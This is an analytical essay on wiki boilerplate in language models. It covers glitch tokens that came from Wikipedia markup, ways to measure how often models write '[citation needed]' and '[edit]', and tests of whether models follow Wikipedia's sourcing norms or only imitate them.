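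The two researchers don't name the program, but it was probably wtf_wikipedia, a JavaScript library that extracts text and data from wikitext. On GitHub, the entry *Merge pull request #573 from sanderland/fix-england* describes a correction to an "incorrect representation of English flag". The username matches the name of Sander Land, one of the two researchers. wtf_wikipedia's *Releases* page lists the same correction under version 10.3.1 as "unicode glitch token".

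The England flag emoji is easy to get wrong. Most national flag emoji are a pair of special letters, but England's is a black flag followed by invisible characters that spell "gbeng" and an end marker. Wikipedia editors add small flags with templates, often beside the names of athletes and teams, and wtf_wikipedia replaces those templates with emoji. If its stored version of a flag is wrong, it writes the same wrong string wherever an editor has used that flag, and byte-pair encoding merges frequently repeated strings into tokens.

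The malformed flag is better evidence than the Dutch and Czech words because it's so unlikely to have come from anywhere else. Many people write "Mediabestanden", but hardly anyone would type a broken sequence of invisible characters by hand. The error that Grokipedia's power-station article shared with Wikipedia's was telling for the same reason.

The broken flag also differs from the Dutch and Czech words, which were presumably on pages that people read. No visitor to Wikipedia saw the flag, because the parser created it in a conversion meant to preserve the template's meaning. A converter that deleted flag templates would have lost the flags without leaving this trace in the vocabulary.

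The correction helps current users of the parser, but it can't change a vocabulary Cohere has already built. Developers also reuse vocabularies. Hayase and colleagues found that the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's. Meta would therefore have inherited any tokens that came from boilerplate in OpenAI's sample, however carefully it cleaned its own training text.

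### Newer tokenizers

More recent work has found under-trained tokens in other models, though not always from wikis. *From Where Words Come* (2026) used Land and Bartolo's software on three code-writing models. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. The researchers attribute this to large code repositories that repeat their own names many times, and argue that a tokenizer should give less weight to repetition within one source. This could also work for wiki boilerplate if the developer counts all of Wikipedia as one source. If each article counts separately, a notice on 100,000 articles is still treated as a word that 100,000 sources use.

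The best recent evidence of wiki text in a vocabulary comes from *Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek V3 and r1*, an informal survey of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The survey started with the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and removed those with nonstandard characters, including most of the Chinese, which left 70,698. It then asked the model twice to repeat each one, and sorted the failures by hand. Willison's January 2025 blog entry *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, which helped publicise the survey, gives the prompt as an instruction to repeat the string "and nothing else".

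This test is rougher than Land and Bartolo's because it relies on the text the model wrote, while theirs uses the probability the model gave each token. A commenter also pointed out that putting quotation marks around a string can change how the tokenizer splits it, so the survey missed some glitch tokens.

Most of the non-English glitch tokens were in Cebuano or other Philippine languages, and the author estimates there are about a hundred of them. Cebuano has little presence on the web apart from its huge, mostly bot-made Wikipedia. The repeated sentences there could easily put Cebuano words into a tokenizer's vocabulary. If DeepSeek's developers then removed most of the repetition from the model's training text, those words would have become rare in it. The survey doesn't establish this, but it's hard to think of another source with so much Cebuano.

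The token "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", supports the idea. When DeepSeek failed to repeat it, it sometimes wrote "°C" or "temperature" instead. The author believes this is because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word when describing temperatures. If so, DeepSeek did learn from some of those articles, but not enough to use the token reliably. The related token "asarangang" never seems to occur as a word by itself, so it may just be an intermediate step that byte-pair encoding produced while building "kasarangang". Fragments like this can be under-trained even when the tokenizer and the model learn from the same text.

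The tokens "Mediefiler" and "Referentziak" in the survey also look like wiki boilerplate, although the author doesn't give an origin for them. "Mediefiler" means "media files" in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and closely matches Llama 2's "Mediabestanden". "Referentziak" looks like the end of "erreferentziak", the Basque word for "references", and may come from the same kind of section heading that was left unchanged on many Yorùbá pages.

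"CategoryTreeLabel" is the most specific of the three. It matches a name in the HTML that a MediaWiki extension uses to display lists of categories. Readers don't see the name on the page, so if it came from a wiki, the tokenizer's sample must have included some raw HTML. When asked to repeat it, DeepSeek often wrote "Categorize".

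## How often models write wiki residue

A model's vocabulary is a poor guide to how much wiki residue it writes, so researchers have to generate text and count. The *emission rate* is the share of generated texts that contain a given string, and it is useful when reported with the prompt and sampling method.

A short search found no published figures for how often models write "[citation needed]", "[edit]" or "Retrieved from". An appendix somewhere may contain a count, but for now any percentage for current models would be a guess. The available evidence comes from very old models that wrote wiki markup constantly, large collections of model output that a researcher could search, and a recent experiment on headings.

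### Networks trained on raw wikitext

Early neural language models sometimes learned from uncleaned wikitext. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) used data from the Hutter Prize, a compression contest. The data is the first 100 million bytes of a dump of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006, so it includes links, templates and the XML tags that mark where each page begins and who last edited it.

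Graves trained his network on the first 96 million bytes. The network had about 21 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and predicted one byte at a time. It could use up to 10,000 characters of earlier text, enough to track open brackets and XML tags.

He printed four pages of its output. The prose makes no sense beyond short phrases, as he acknowledges, but the markup is much better. The network closes nested XML tags, puts matching equals signs around most headings, and places "See also" lists towards the ends of articles. It also writes three template calls: `{{place-or-line}}`, `{{Linux}}` and `{{main|Unmanned Justice Address}}`. "Main" is a real template that sends readers to a fuller article on a section's subject. The network puts it directly under the section's heading, as editors do, but invents the article's title.

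Markup is probably easier to learn than prose because it is more regular. Graves says that plain text is harder to predict than XML tags.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) repeated the exercise with the same data. His excerpts include a made-up address on a Yahoo site and a "cite journal" template with the identifier "Cerling Nonforest Department" and the format "Newlymeslated". The model had learned the form of a journal citation, but the citation did not refer to a real journal.

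Another excerpt is a complete XML record for a page called "Antichrist", which redirects to "Christianity". Karpathy points out that the model made up the timestamp and the identification number. The model copied the edit comment, "Automated conversion", from its training data. Graves reproduces a real record from 2002 with the same comment, which a conversion script had left there.

Karpathy trained another network on essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and it put a bracketed footnote number after one of its sentences. Karpathy joked that it had learned to support its own arguments. The excerpt has no matching footnote.

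Neither Graves's sample nor Karpathy's excerpts contain "[citation needed]", which is unsurprising because the tag was less than a year old when Wikipedia made the dump, and the dump would store it as a template call anyway. "[edit]" and "Retrieved from" are also missing, as expected with a dump.

These samples show that a model trained on raw markup will write it readily. They aren't enough to estimate a rate, even for these two networks, because four pages is very little text and Karpathy picked what he calls "a few fun excerpts". He also published 100,000 characters of output, but counting the templates there would measure only one small model trained only on wikitext.

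### Collections of output from later models

OpenAI released a much better collection for this purpose with GPT-2. For each model size, it includes 250,000 texts sampled without restriction and 250,000 sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. It also includes 250,000 documents from the test portion of WebText, the corpus OpenAI trained the model on. A researcher could search the model's texts and the human documents for the same string and compare how often it appears in each.

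OpenAI removed Wikipedia's pages from WebText, so any "[citation needed]" in the human documents would come from mirrors, blogs, comment threads and other websites that use the tag. The result could therefore show how GPT-2 picks up the tag from these sources, but not what a model learns from Wikipedia itself.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) generated 256,000 texts from newer models, 16,000 from each of 16 models. The models came from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families and had 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each text started from one of 36 short prompts with no particular topic, such as "Actually," or "This article presents,".

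Kwon and Zou left out the *chat template*, the markers that normally show which words are the user's. Without it, the models wrote stories, exam questions, mathematics and computer code, whereas with it they often answered with a short question about what the user wanted. How often an assistant writes wiki residue could therefore depend heavily on whether the template is used.

Kwon and Zou also counted several kinds of leftover text, though their main analysis doesn't include wiki strings. About 6.8 percent of the outputs fell into repetition, which they define as a phrase of at least ten characters that occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5 percent of the text. Some of the repeated phrases were clearly from web pages. One Llama text repeated an invitation to follow somebody on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and some of its links worked. Kwon and Zou used regular expressions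 to search for social-media accounts and email addresses, and they give rates of 0.78 percent for Llama and 0.35 percent for Qwen, apparently as shares of the repetitive texts.

The same kind of search would find "[edit]" or "Jump to navigation". It wouldn't require running the models again, because Kwon and Zou have released the generated texts, although they say they filter the released data for harmful and personal material. A count should record only whether each text contains the string, since a looping text could otherwise add the same tag a hundred times.

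A researcher also needs texts that nobody has cleaned up or chosen for readability, since either could easily remove the residue along with other faults. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generated text, sets a good example. It picks its printed samples at random from fixed banks of 1,024, without inspecting them first, and keeps special tokens and broken characters in place.

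Two search tools could help researchers look for wiki residue in training data. infini-gram counts how often a string occurs in a very large corpus, and OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's output that also occur word for word in its training text. Researchers would still have to generate texts to measure how often a model writes wiki residue.

### Freeburg's experiment with missing headings

The experiment closest to a test of wiki residue is an August 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Freeburg. It covers structural markup, mostly in Markdown: headings, list markers, horizontal rules and the ">" signs that set off quoted passages. It does not test "[citation needed]" or other wiki tags, but it examines both what training corpora contain and whether models reproduce it.

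Freeburg first measured structural markup in 13 public corpora. Among the large web corpora, 4.0 percent of documents in C4 contained such markup, compared with 21.5 percent in FineWeb and 27.2 percent in DCLM. The share was 74 percent in a collection of PDFs that a vision model had converted to text. Two models trained on "the web" may therefore have had very different amounts of markup in their training data, depending on which extractor and filters the developers used. The same is probably true of wiki tags, but these figures don't measure how common those tags are.

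Some of the figures are also shaky. Freeburg admits that seven of the original ten rows can't be reproduced, because the sample sizes, dates and sampling method of the first run weren't recorded. For the three web corpora, a repeat measurement of the share with any markup agreed well with the first. But for the PDF collection, the share of documents with Markdown headings fell from 33.3 to about 20 percent.

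The writing experiment used public-domain books in three versions, with Markdown headings, with the same headings as plain lines, and with no headings. Freeburg gave nearly 8,000 tokens of a book to each of four base models, which had between 0.6 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, and had them continue for up to 384 tokens. At 31 places in 12 books, the author next began a new chapter with only a label such as "CHAPTER IV." Freeburg deleted these labels to see whether the models would put a heading there.

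Three of the models never did. The smallest did so once, in a text that had already collapsed into repetition.

Freeburg had the models choose the most likely token at every step, a method called *greedy decoding*, and in every setting at least 84 percent of the continuations fell into repetitive loops. Only 77 of 1,328 passed the check for repetition. A model that keeps repeating one sentence is unlikely to start a new chapter. Karpathy saw the same problem in 2015, when his Paul Graham model, at close to greedy settings, wrote "the same thing that was a startup" over and over.

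Freeburg therefore ran the two smallest models again with random sampling, and the loops disappeared. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still wrote no headings in 31 texts. The only heading the detection program found in the 0.6-billion-parameter model's texts was actually a numbered endnote.

The result may partly reflect the prompt, since 8,000 tokens without a heading are good evidence that the document doesn't use headings. In a separate test, deleting a heading made the prose after it harder for all five base models to predict, so the models do use headings when they are present. In an exploratory analysis, Freeburg also found that Markdown in the prompt raised the probability of markup in the continuation.

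By analogy, a prompt with "[edit]" beside its first heading should make another "[edit]" more likely, and a long prompt without wiki markup may make it less likely. A test of wiki residue should therefore use prompts that don't contain the strings being counted, or treat prompts that do as a separate condition.

### The rate in the training text

How often a model writes a string means little unless we know how common the string was in its training data. A model that writes "[citation needed]" in 5 percent of its articles could be overusing or underusing the tag compared with that data.

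For uncleaned English Wikipedia, the baseline is easy to estimate. About 604,000 pages had the tag in June 2025, and Penedo's FineWiki dataset, which dates from that August, has about 6.6 million English pages:

$$\frac{604{,}000}{6{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.09$$

A model that perfectly imitated those articles with their tags intact would therefore put at least one "[citation needed]" in about 9 percent of the articles it wrote. The true figure is probably a little lower, since the May 2024 count, which covers only articles, was about 7 percent.

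The rate for a whole training corpus would be much lower. If 1 percent of a corpus's documents were uncleaned Wikipedia articles and the tag occurred nowhere else, a model that reproduced the corpus faithfully, with no prompt, would write the tag in about one text in 1,100. For a model trained only on C4, whose builders deleted the standard tag, the baseline is close to zero.

Length also matters, because the 9 percent applies to complete articles, and a generated text that stops after a few paragraphs has fewer chances to include a tag. If the tags were spread evenly, a text a fifth as long as the average article should have one about 2 percent of the time. A simple fix is to cut the training documents to the length of the generated ones before counting.

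The expected frequency also differs between strings. In rendered pages, nearly every section heading has an "[edit]" link, so a model that reproduces these pages accurately should write "[edit]" far more often than "[citation needed]". A model that writes only "[citation needed]" probably learned it from text whose extractor had removed the edit links, or from people who typed the tag by hand.

### How sampling can hide a tag

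Even a model that has learned the Wikipedia baseline exactly might never reproduce it in its output. If an average article has 50 sentences, a chance of only about 0.2 percent that a tag follows any given sentence is enough for 9 percent of articles to contain one.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it would omit the tag except where the preceding text makes it unusually likely. Kwon and Zou's study used top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90 percent probability and could easily exclude a token with a 0.2 percent chance. OpenAI's restricted samples might exclude the tag too, if an opening bracket isn't among the 40 most likely tokens after a full stop. In text with footnote numbers, an opening bracket is common, but the same problem arises at the next token, which could be a number or the word "citation".

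Only unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns them, so GPT-2's unrestricted texts better reflect what it learned. Texts sampled with restrictions are closer to what users of a product are likely to read. Comparing the counts in OpenAI's two sets would show how much the restriction reduces wiki residue.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can avoid much of this problem. After each sentence *i* of a text, the researcher calculates the probability that the model would write the whole tag next, and then adds the results:

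$$E = \sum_i P(\text{"[citation needed]"} \mid \text{text up to the end of sentence } i)$$

*E* is the expected number of tags at those points in the text, whether or not any appear. Freeburg used a similar sum for markup and detected the effect of Markdown in the prompt, which the count of restored headings couldn't show. The method needs far fewer texts than counting, but it doesn't work for commercial models whose developers keep the probabilities private.

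Measuring how often models write these strings requires many texts because the strings may be rare. If a string has a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent texts is $(1-p)^n$. The table gives the rate at which this chance is one in twenty. At lower rates, the chance is higher.

| Collection | Texts for each model | Rate that would go unnoticed one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
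| Freeburg's deleted chapter labels | 31 | 1 in 11 |
| *Hacking Generative Perplexity* | 1,024 | 1 in 340 |
| Kwon and Zou | 16,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 texts, for each sampling method | 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 |

Freeburg reports that the models restored headings at a rate of zero, with an interval from zero to zero. That interval is too narrow for a sample of 31 texts. Even if the models restored a heading in one text in eleven, a sample that size could still show none. Some of the texts come from the same book, so they aren't fully independent, and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

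### Prompts and models for a proper test

A sound test would use at least three prompt conditions. In the first, the prompt is empty. In the second, the model continues the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article, preferably about an invented subject so that it can't reproduce a memorised page. In the third, it receives an ordinary question, such as how long to boil an egg.

With no prompt, a base model should produce wiki residue roughly as often as it appears in the training text. A prompt that opens like a Wikipedia article should raise the rate, because the likely continuation is more of a wiki page. "[edit]" in the answer to an ordinary question about eggs would be the clearest sign that residue has spread beyond the kind of text it came from.

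Each condition should include both base models and the assistants made from them, because training a model as an assistant changes its formatting greatly. Freeburg cites a study in which a classifier tried to identify which of four families a model belonged to from its Markdown alone. It was right 77.7 percent of the time for assistants and 38.5 percent for base models, where guessing would score 25 percent. Developers who reward clean answers may remove most of the wiki residue at this stage, or the model may keep it for requests that resemble wiki pages. Only a comparison of both versions of the same model could show which happens.

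Anyone publishing a rate should also report the model's version, the length limit, the temperature, any restriction on tokens, and whether the chat template was used. Without these details, readers can't check the rate, as happened when Freeburg's records were lost.

### "Retrieved from" and other ambiguous strings

Researchers have to choose which strings to count before they read the outputs, because otherwise they will tend to choose whatever happened to turn up. Most of the strings also occur outside wikis, so each needs a rule for which occurrences to count.

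| String | What else a search would find | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| "[citation needed]" | jokes, forum replies and sentences about the tag | keep every match and sort them by hand |
| "[edit]" | notes in which a forum user marks a correction | require a heading just before it |
| "Retrieved from" | references in APA style | require an address in quotation marks |
| "Jump to navigation" | accessibility links on other websites | require "Jump to search" next to it |
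| "v t e" | very little | require the three letters to stand alone |
| Double braces | computer code and mathematical formulas | require the name of a wiki template |

"Retrieved from" is the most misleading of these because it also appears in American Psychological Association (APA) references, a style that students and researchers use widely. In APA's sixth edition, many references to online sources end with "Retrieved from" and the address. The seventh edition mostly drops the phrase but keeps a dated version, such as "Retrieved 7 October 2026, from" (in a writer's own date format), for pages that are likely to change.

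In the two lines below, `ADDRESS` stands for a web address, and the reference is invented:

```
Retrieved from "ADDRESS"
Harrow, A. (2015). A history of snooker halls. Retrieved from ADDRESS
```

MediaWiki adds the first line to a page, while the second is an ordinary essay reference. The quotation marks are a good clue, as is the position, because MediaWiki's line stands by itself after the article. A Wikipedia address isn't enough, since a student citing Wikipedia in APA style will also write "Retrieved from" before one.

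An assistant that writes a reading list could use the phrase "Retrieved from" a dozen times without producing any wiki residue. A simple search for the phrase would therefore probably overstate the rate, especially for assistants whose users often ask for references. Wikipedia's own references add to the confusion, because many end in "Retrieved" and a date, without "from".

Searching for "citation needed" without its brackets causes a similar problem, because Molly White's newsletter about the technology industry has that name and a media-criticism podcast is called *Citations Needed*. An exact match would miss tags with a capital letter or an extra space, so the program should ignore capitalization and spacing but require the brackets.

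### What an occurrence can mean

Even a genuine "[citation needed]" can appear in a text for several reasons, and only some of them make it a leftover. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason | Example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model is continuing a wiki page | A base model receives the start of an article about a gun and adds "It entered service in 1938.[citation needed]" | headings, footnote numbers and other wiki features nearby |
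| The user asked for wiki style | An assistant writes a mock encyclopedia entry about the user's cat | the request itself |
| It is a joke | "Sharks live in the sea.[citation needed]" | a claim that nobody would dispute |
| It holds a place for a missing source | A draft report has "Sales rose by 12 percent [citation needed]" | a specific claim in text that somebody will revise |
| It is a misplaced leftover | An answer about boiling eggs ends with the tag for no apparent reason | nothing in the request or the text that explains it |

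The joke is almost as old as the tag. In 2008, Matt Mechtley made "[citation needed]" stickers and encouraged people to put them on advertisements. At a 2010 rally in Washington led by the television hosts Jon Stewart and Stephen Colbert, some people carried the tag on placards. In both cases the tag kept its original meaning as a request to back up a claim.

Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, often puts "[citation needed]" after obvious statements as a joke, including in his 2014 book *What If?*. The joke works because Wikipedia's editors don't require citations for common knowledge.

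A model that learned from enough of this humour might write "[citation needed]" after claims that don't need a citation. That might mean the model had learned the joke correctly, but a reader who didn't know the joke could take it as proof that the model doesn't understand when a source is necessary. Forum users also post the tag as a complete reply to a claim they doubt, to challenge another person rather than to annotate their own text.

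The prompt conditions help separate these cases. A base model given an encyclopedic opening will mostly be continuing a wiki page, so its tags are faithful imitation, however untidy. An assistant answering an ordinary question has no page to continue, so any tags it writes would be a joke, a placeholder or a leftover. People would still have to read and sort those answers, ideally two readers working separately and without knowing which model wrote which text. They should have an "unclear" category, because some cases can't be settled from the text.

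Kwon and Zou describe a similar case in which DeepSeek produced a mathematics problem and solution, laid out as a conversation between a "human" and "gpt" in a format that people use to share ChatGPT conversations. They suggest that DeepSeek had either trained on that conversation and memorised it, or learned the format and made up the contents. We can't tell which from the text alone, just as we can't tell from a lone "[citation needed]" whether the model memorised the plausible sentence before it or made it up.

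## Whether models use "[citation needed]" as editors do

An editor who follows the sourcing norm and a model that imitates editors' tagging can both put "[citation needed]" on the same sentence. Distinguishing them requires cases in which they would behave differently, and the table lists four. "Imitation" here means predicting the tag from easy cues such as wording, topic and page layout.

| Test | What following the norm predicts | What imitation predicts |
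|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims | tags on claims open to challenge, none on common knowledge | tags on sentences worded like the ones editors have tagged |
| Giving a reason | a reason that fits the claim, and a different decision when the reason no longer applies | a plausible reason that has little to do with the decision |
| Other kinds of text | a source, a request for one or a softer claim in a letter or report too | tags only in text that resembles a wiki page |
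| Adding a source | no tag once a source supports the claim | no tag beside anything that looks like a reference |

A model that predicted well enough would pass all four tests, and then it might not matter much which word we used for its behavior. Passing only one is weak evidence, as a small program from 2019 shows.

### Choosing claims

Redi and colleagues, who compiled the editors' reasons for requiring a citation, also trained a detector to predict which sentences need one. They took 10,000 sentences with citations and 10,000 without from Featured Articles, which Wikipedia's editors rate most highly. The balance matters because most sentences on Wikipedia have no tag, so a program that never flagged a sentence would be right nearly all the time.

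The detector, a recurrent network like the ones Graves and Karpathy trained on wikitext, reached an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of sentences needing citations that a program finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Individual editors who judged sentences from Featured Articles scored 0.77 because they asked for citations too often. An editor working alone on an unfamiliar article tends to be cautious, whereas the detector had learned from the combined decisions of many editors.

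The detector could score well partly by learning where Wikipedia editors put citations. In Featured Articles, the best predictor of whether a sentence had a citation was whether it came from the opening section, where editors often leave out citations because the same claim has one further down. Being in that section had a correlation of −0.62 with having a citation. The best single word, "say", had a correlation of only 0.11.

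Redi and colleagues also built a set of sentences that editors had tagged with "[citation needed]". In that set, whether a sentence was in the article's opening section didn't help predict the tag, and the best word cues correlated with it at about 0.05. The tags are harder to predict than the footnotes in polished articles, which makes sense if they mostly reflect where someone happened to object.

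Nobody seems to have tested newer language models on exactly this task. In the closest test, *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) gave 11 models pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked each model to pick the sentence that should receive a citation. They compared the models' answers with those of 402 people recruited for the study.

The sentences came from a dataset of text that editors had tagged for faults such as vague wording, jargon, bias or a missing medical source. Ando and Harada sorted the faults into eight categories, drew 750 sentences from each, and paired each sentence with one from a different category. Removing fragments left 2,596 pairs.

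DeepSeek's model agreed with the human choice most often, in 62.7 percent of pairs, and GPT-5 agreed in 61.2 percent. The smallest Llama model scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. Based on the published preference rates, a rule that always picked whichever of the two categories people preferred overall would score about 57 percent.

Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The scores look poor, but the best models are close to the rate of human agreement if that rate is 65 percent, and far below it if it's 90 percent.

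The result for sentences that editors had marked as needing a citation is more interesting. The table shows how often people and some of the models chose three kinds of sentence.

| Who chose | Marked "citation needed" | Contains a number | Names a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
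| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0% | 55.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Large | 61.2% | 56.7% | 45.4% |
| Command R+ | 60.4% | 57.6% | 50.2% |

Every model except the smallest Llama chose the marked sentences more often than people did. Ando and Harada report a largest gap of 27.4 percent, which is relative to the human rate and equals about 16 percentage points. They attribute this gap to closed models in their introduction, but in their results it comes from Llama 70B, an open model.

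They interpret the gap as a strong effect of training data. The tag is common on Wikipedia, so the models would have learned that such sentences need citations. That could be right, but the experiment doesn't compare models that had the tags in their training text with models that didn't. Many conversion programs delete the tags, and C4's filter removes the standard one, so we can't assume a given model has seen many of them.

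Ando and Harada count "medical citation needed" as a form of "citation needed". People also preferred to see citations on medical sentences, but if models favour medical claims more consistently than people do, that alone could produce much of the gap. Separate figures for medical and non-medical sentences would help to settle this, as would a set of sentences that editors tagged only after the models' training data ended, which the models couldn't have memorised as tagged.

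The result can also be read more favourably. Editors set the norm for using the tag, and the people in this study weren't chosen for their experience as Wikipedia editors. A model that picks the tagged sentences more often than laypeople do is agreeing with editors, whatever the cause. Ando and Harada treat this as a fault because they aim to match what readers want.

That reading is less convincing for some models given how often they chose sentences with numbers or names. Editors regard statistics as a standard reason to ask for a source, and Wikipedia is especially strict about claims about living people. Llama 70B picked the tagged sentences most often but chose sentences with names less often than any other model. It seems to have learned something about which sentences editors tag, but not two of their main reasons for tagging them. This criticism applies less to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet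 4, which came within a percentage point of the human rate for numbers.

Editors had marked a fault in every sentence in the study, so the results can't show whether a model would leave an unobjectionable sentence alone.

A stricter test would keep the sentence the same and change the article around it. For example, Wikipedia's editors don't require a citation for "The detective dies in the last chapter" in an article about the novel, because the book itself is the source, but they might well want one in a biography of the author's brother. A model that relies only on the sentence's wording would give "[citation needed]" the same probability in both articles.

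### Reasons and their application

Redi and colleagues also adapted their detector to predict why a sentence needs a citation, using about 4,000 sentences that crowdworkers had labelled with one of eight reasons. It did much worse at this, with an average F1 score of 0.28. The score was 0.61 for historical facts, 0.20 for statistics and 0.04 for controversial claims.

A program spotted where citations belong better than individual editors did, but it could seldom identify why they were needed. Some of this weakness comes from the small amount of data, and the crowdworkers themselves agreed on a reason only about 63 percent of the time. Even so, a model's success at placing citations doesn't imply much about its ability to identify the reasons for them.

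Modern chatbots can explain themselves fluently, and a model can recite the verifiability policy because it is on many web pages. Reciting the policy doesn't show that it guides the model's decisions. The best evidence on whether it does comes from a different Wikipedia rule.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested models on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which includes a rule against stating opinions as facts. They used real edits that editors had flagged as biased, along with the editors' corrected versions. In the detection task, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium had to label 300 of these texts, half of them biased, and give a reason for each label. Some prompts had only a minimal definition of neutrality, while others included Wikipedia's own wording or ten labelled examples.

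Average accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with Wikipedia's policy and no examples, reached 63 percent (the paper's summary gives 64). The choice of prompt, including whether it contained the policy, made no statistically significant difference for any of the three models.

The models also made different mistakes. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83 percent of the texts biased, while Mistral-Medium leaned towards calling them neutral.

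The models' explanations suggest that they used loaded words as a shortcut for detecting bias. They did best on texts with an obviously loaded word, such as "brilliant", and sometimes objected to such a word when it was harmless. For example, GPT-4 labelled a sentence biased because it said "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as a fact. GPT-4 accurately described a real rule, but the rule didn't apply, because the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

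For the correction task, Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased texts under four sets of instructions. GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37 percent of its removals matched theirs. The editors typically deleted two or three words and added one or two. GPT-4 deleted about six and added eight, even though some prompts told it to change only what was necessary.

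At first sight, GPT-4 seemed much better at fixing bias than at finding it. This is possible because in the correction task an editor has already decided that the text breaks the rule, so the model only has to produce something that sounds neutral. Detection requires deciding whether the rule applies at all. A model could learn what compliant text looks like and still not recognize when a text breaks the rule.

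The same split could easily occur with sources. A model told that a sentence needs a citation might competently add a reference, soften the claim or attach the tag, but that would show little about whether it could identify the sentence by itself.

I would be wary of making too much of the size of the gap, though, because the two scores aren't on the same scale.

A model that deletes many words will remove many of the right ones by chance, which raises the 79 percent and lowers the 37. Detection is also hard for people. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowdworkers shown a biased sentence found the biased word only 37 percent of the time. All three models date from early 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better at both tasks.

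Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed 147 people rewrites without saying who had written them. The participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's about 70 percent of the time. GPT-4 may therefore understand fairly well what the public considers neutral, which isn't quite the rule Wikipedia's editors apply.

### Other kinds of text

Wikipedia's sourcing norm is a specific form of the general norm that people should be able to back up what they assert. A model that had learned the general norm should show some sign of it in other kinds of writing.

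The 2019 detector failed this test when Redi and colleagues tried it on sentences from British and American political debates, which other researchers had labelled as worth fact-checking or not. It tended to label nearly all of them as not needing a citation. Politicians make many claims that need checking, but they don't phrase them as an encyclopedia would.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten current commercial chatbots for invented references across four academic fields. In a control condition, where the models were not asked for citations, none of their 3,030 responses contained a formal one. If the responses were independent, a true rate of about 1 in 1,000 would still produce no formal citations in a sample of this size about one time in twenty.

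We would expect this result if models imitate web text, since most conversational answers on the web have no reference list. But models could still be following a norm. People answering a question in conversation don't add footnotes either, but they may say "I think" or mention where they read something, and a count of formal citations misses both. A fairer test would give the model some claims it has good grounds for and some it doesn't, and check whether it hedges more on the second group.

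### Adding a source

None of these studies tests whether a model stops adding "[citation needed]" to a claim once the claim has a source. The experiment would be simple, but it would need a control. Sentences with a footnote number are less likely to be tagged "[citation needed]" on Wikipedia, so a model that only imitates this pattern would also omit the tag after a footnote.

Take the invented claim "The Harrow gun entered service in 1938." The prompt could give it four kinds of support:

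| Support in the prompt | Following the norm | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| none | tag | tag |
| a footnote to an army record that gives the date | no tag | no tag |
| a footnote to a history of snooker halls | tag, or a complaint about the source | no tag |
| the army record, quoted earlier in plain prose without a footnote | no tag | tag |

Only the last two rows separate the explanations. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could compare the two footnotes directly:

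$$D = P(\text{tag} \mid \text{irrelevant source}) - P(\text{tag} \mid \text{supporting source})$$

*D* should be close to zero if the model responds only to the presence of a footnote, and positive if it responds to what the source contains. The researcher would need to use many claims and swap the sources between them, so that the result didn't depend on a particular title or date.

### Drafts that arrive already declined

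Wikipedia's editors have noticed that models seem to reproduce one template without regard to its purpose. New editors can submit draft articles for review through Articles for Creation, and a template at the top of each draft shows its status. According to Wikipedia's advice page *Signs of AI writing*, a new editor occasionally creates a draft that the template already marks as declined. The template gives no reviewer's reason, because no reviewer has read the draft. The author then asks on a help page why it was declined.

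The cause is a single letter. In `{{AfC submission|d}}`, the "d" sets the status to "declined".

The page also mentions machine-written drafts with maintenance tags that make no sense on a new page. One copy of Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* has an example from a December 2025 draft about an American journalist:

```
{{AfC submission|d|date=January 2025}}
{{Use mdy dates|date=January 2025}}
{{BLP sources|date=January 2025}}
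```

The last line is a banner marking a biography of a living person as needing better sources, and it is dated eleven months before the version of the draft that contains it. Another example, from February 2025, has a template dated September 2022. In another copy of the page, that example also has templates marking the article as protected, and only an administrator can protect an article.

On Wikipedia, each of these templates records something a person did. A reviewer declined a draft, an editor found the sources too thin, or an administrator restricted a page. A model that had only learned what usually appears at the top of a wiki page would write these templates even if none of this had happened.

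The user may have asked for the template, however. According to the advice page, the chatbot "apparently offers" to add a submission template, and an author who wants a review would naturally accept. In that case the template is there for a good reason and only the "d" is wrong. The model may have guessed that the letter stood for "draft", which would be a mistake about template code and have little to do with norms.

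A request for a submission template doesn't explain the old dates or the banner about sources. But the author could have copied those from an existing article or an earlier version of the same draft, and a leftover from January 2025 would look the same. The page gives no counts, and its editors usually can't see the conversation that produced a draft. They also treat an empty "declined" notice as strong evidence of machine writing, so some drafts may be recorded as machine-written partly because of the notice.

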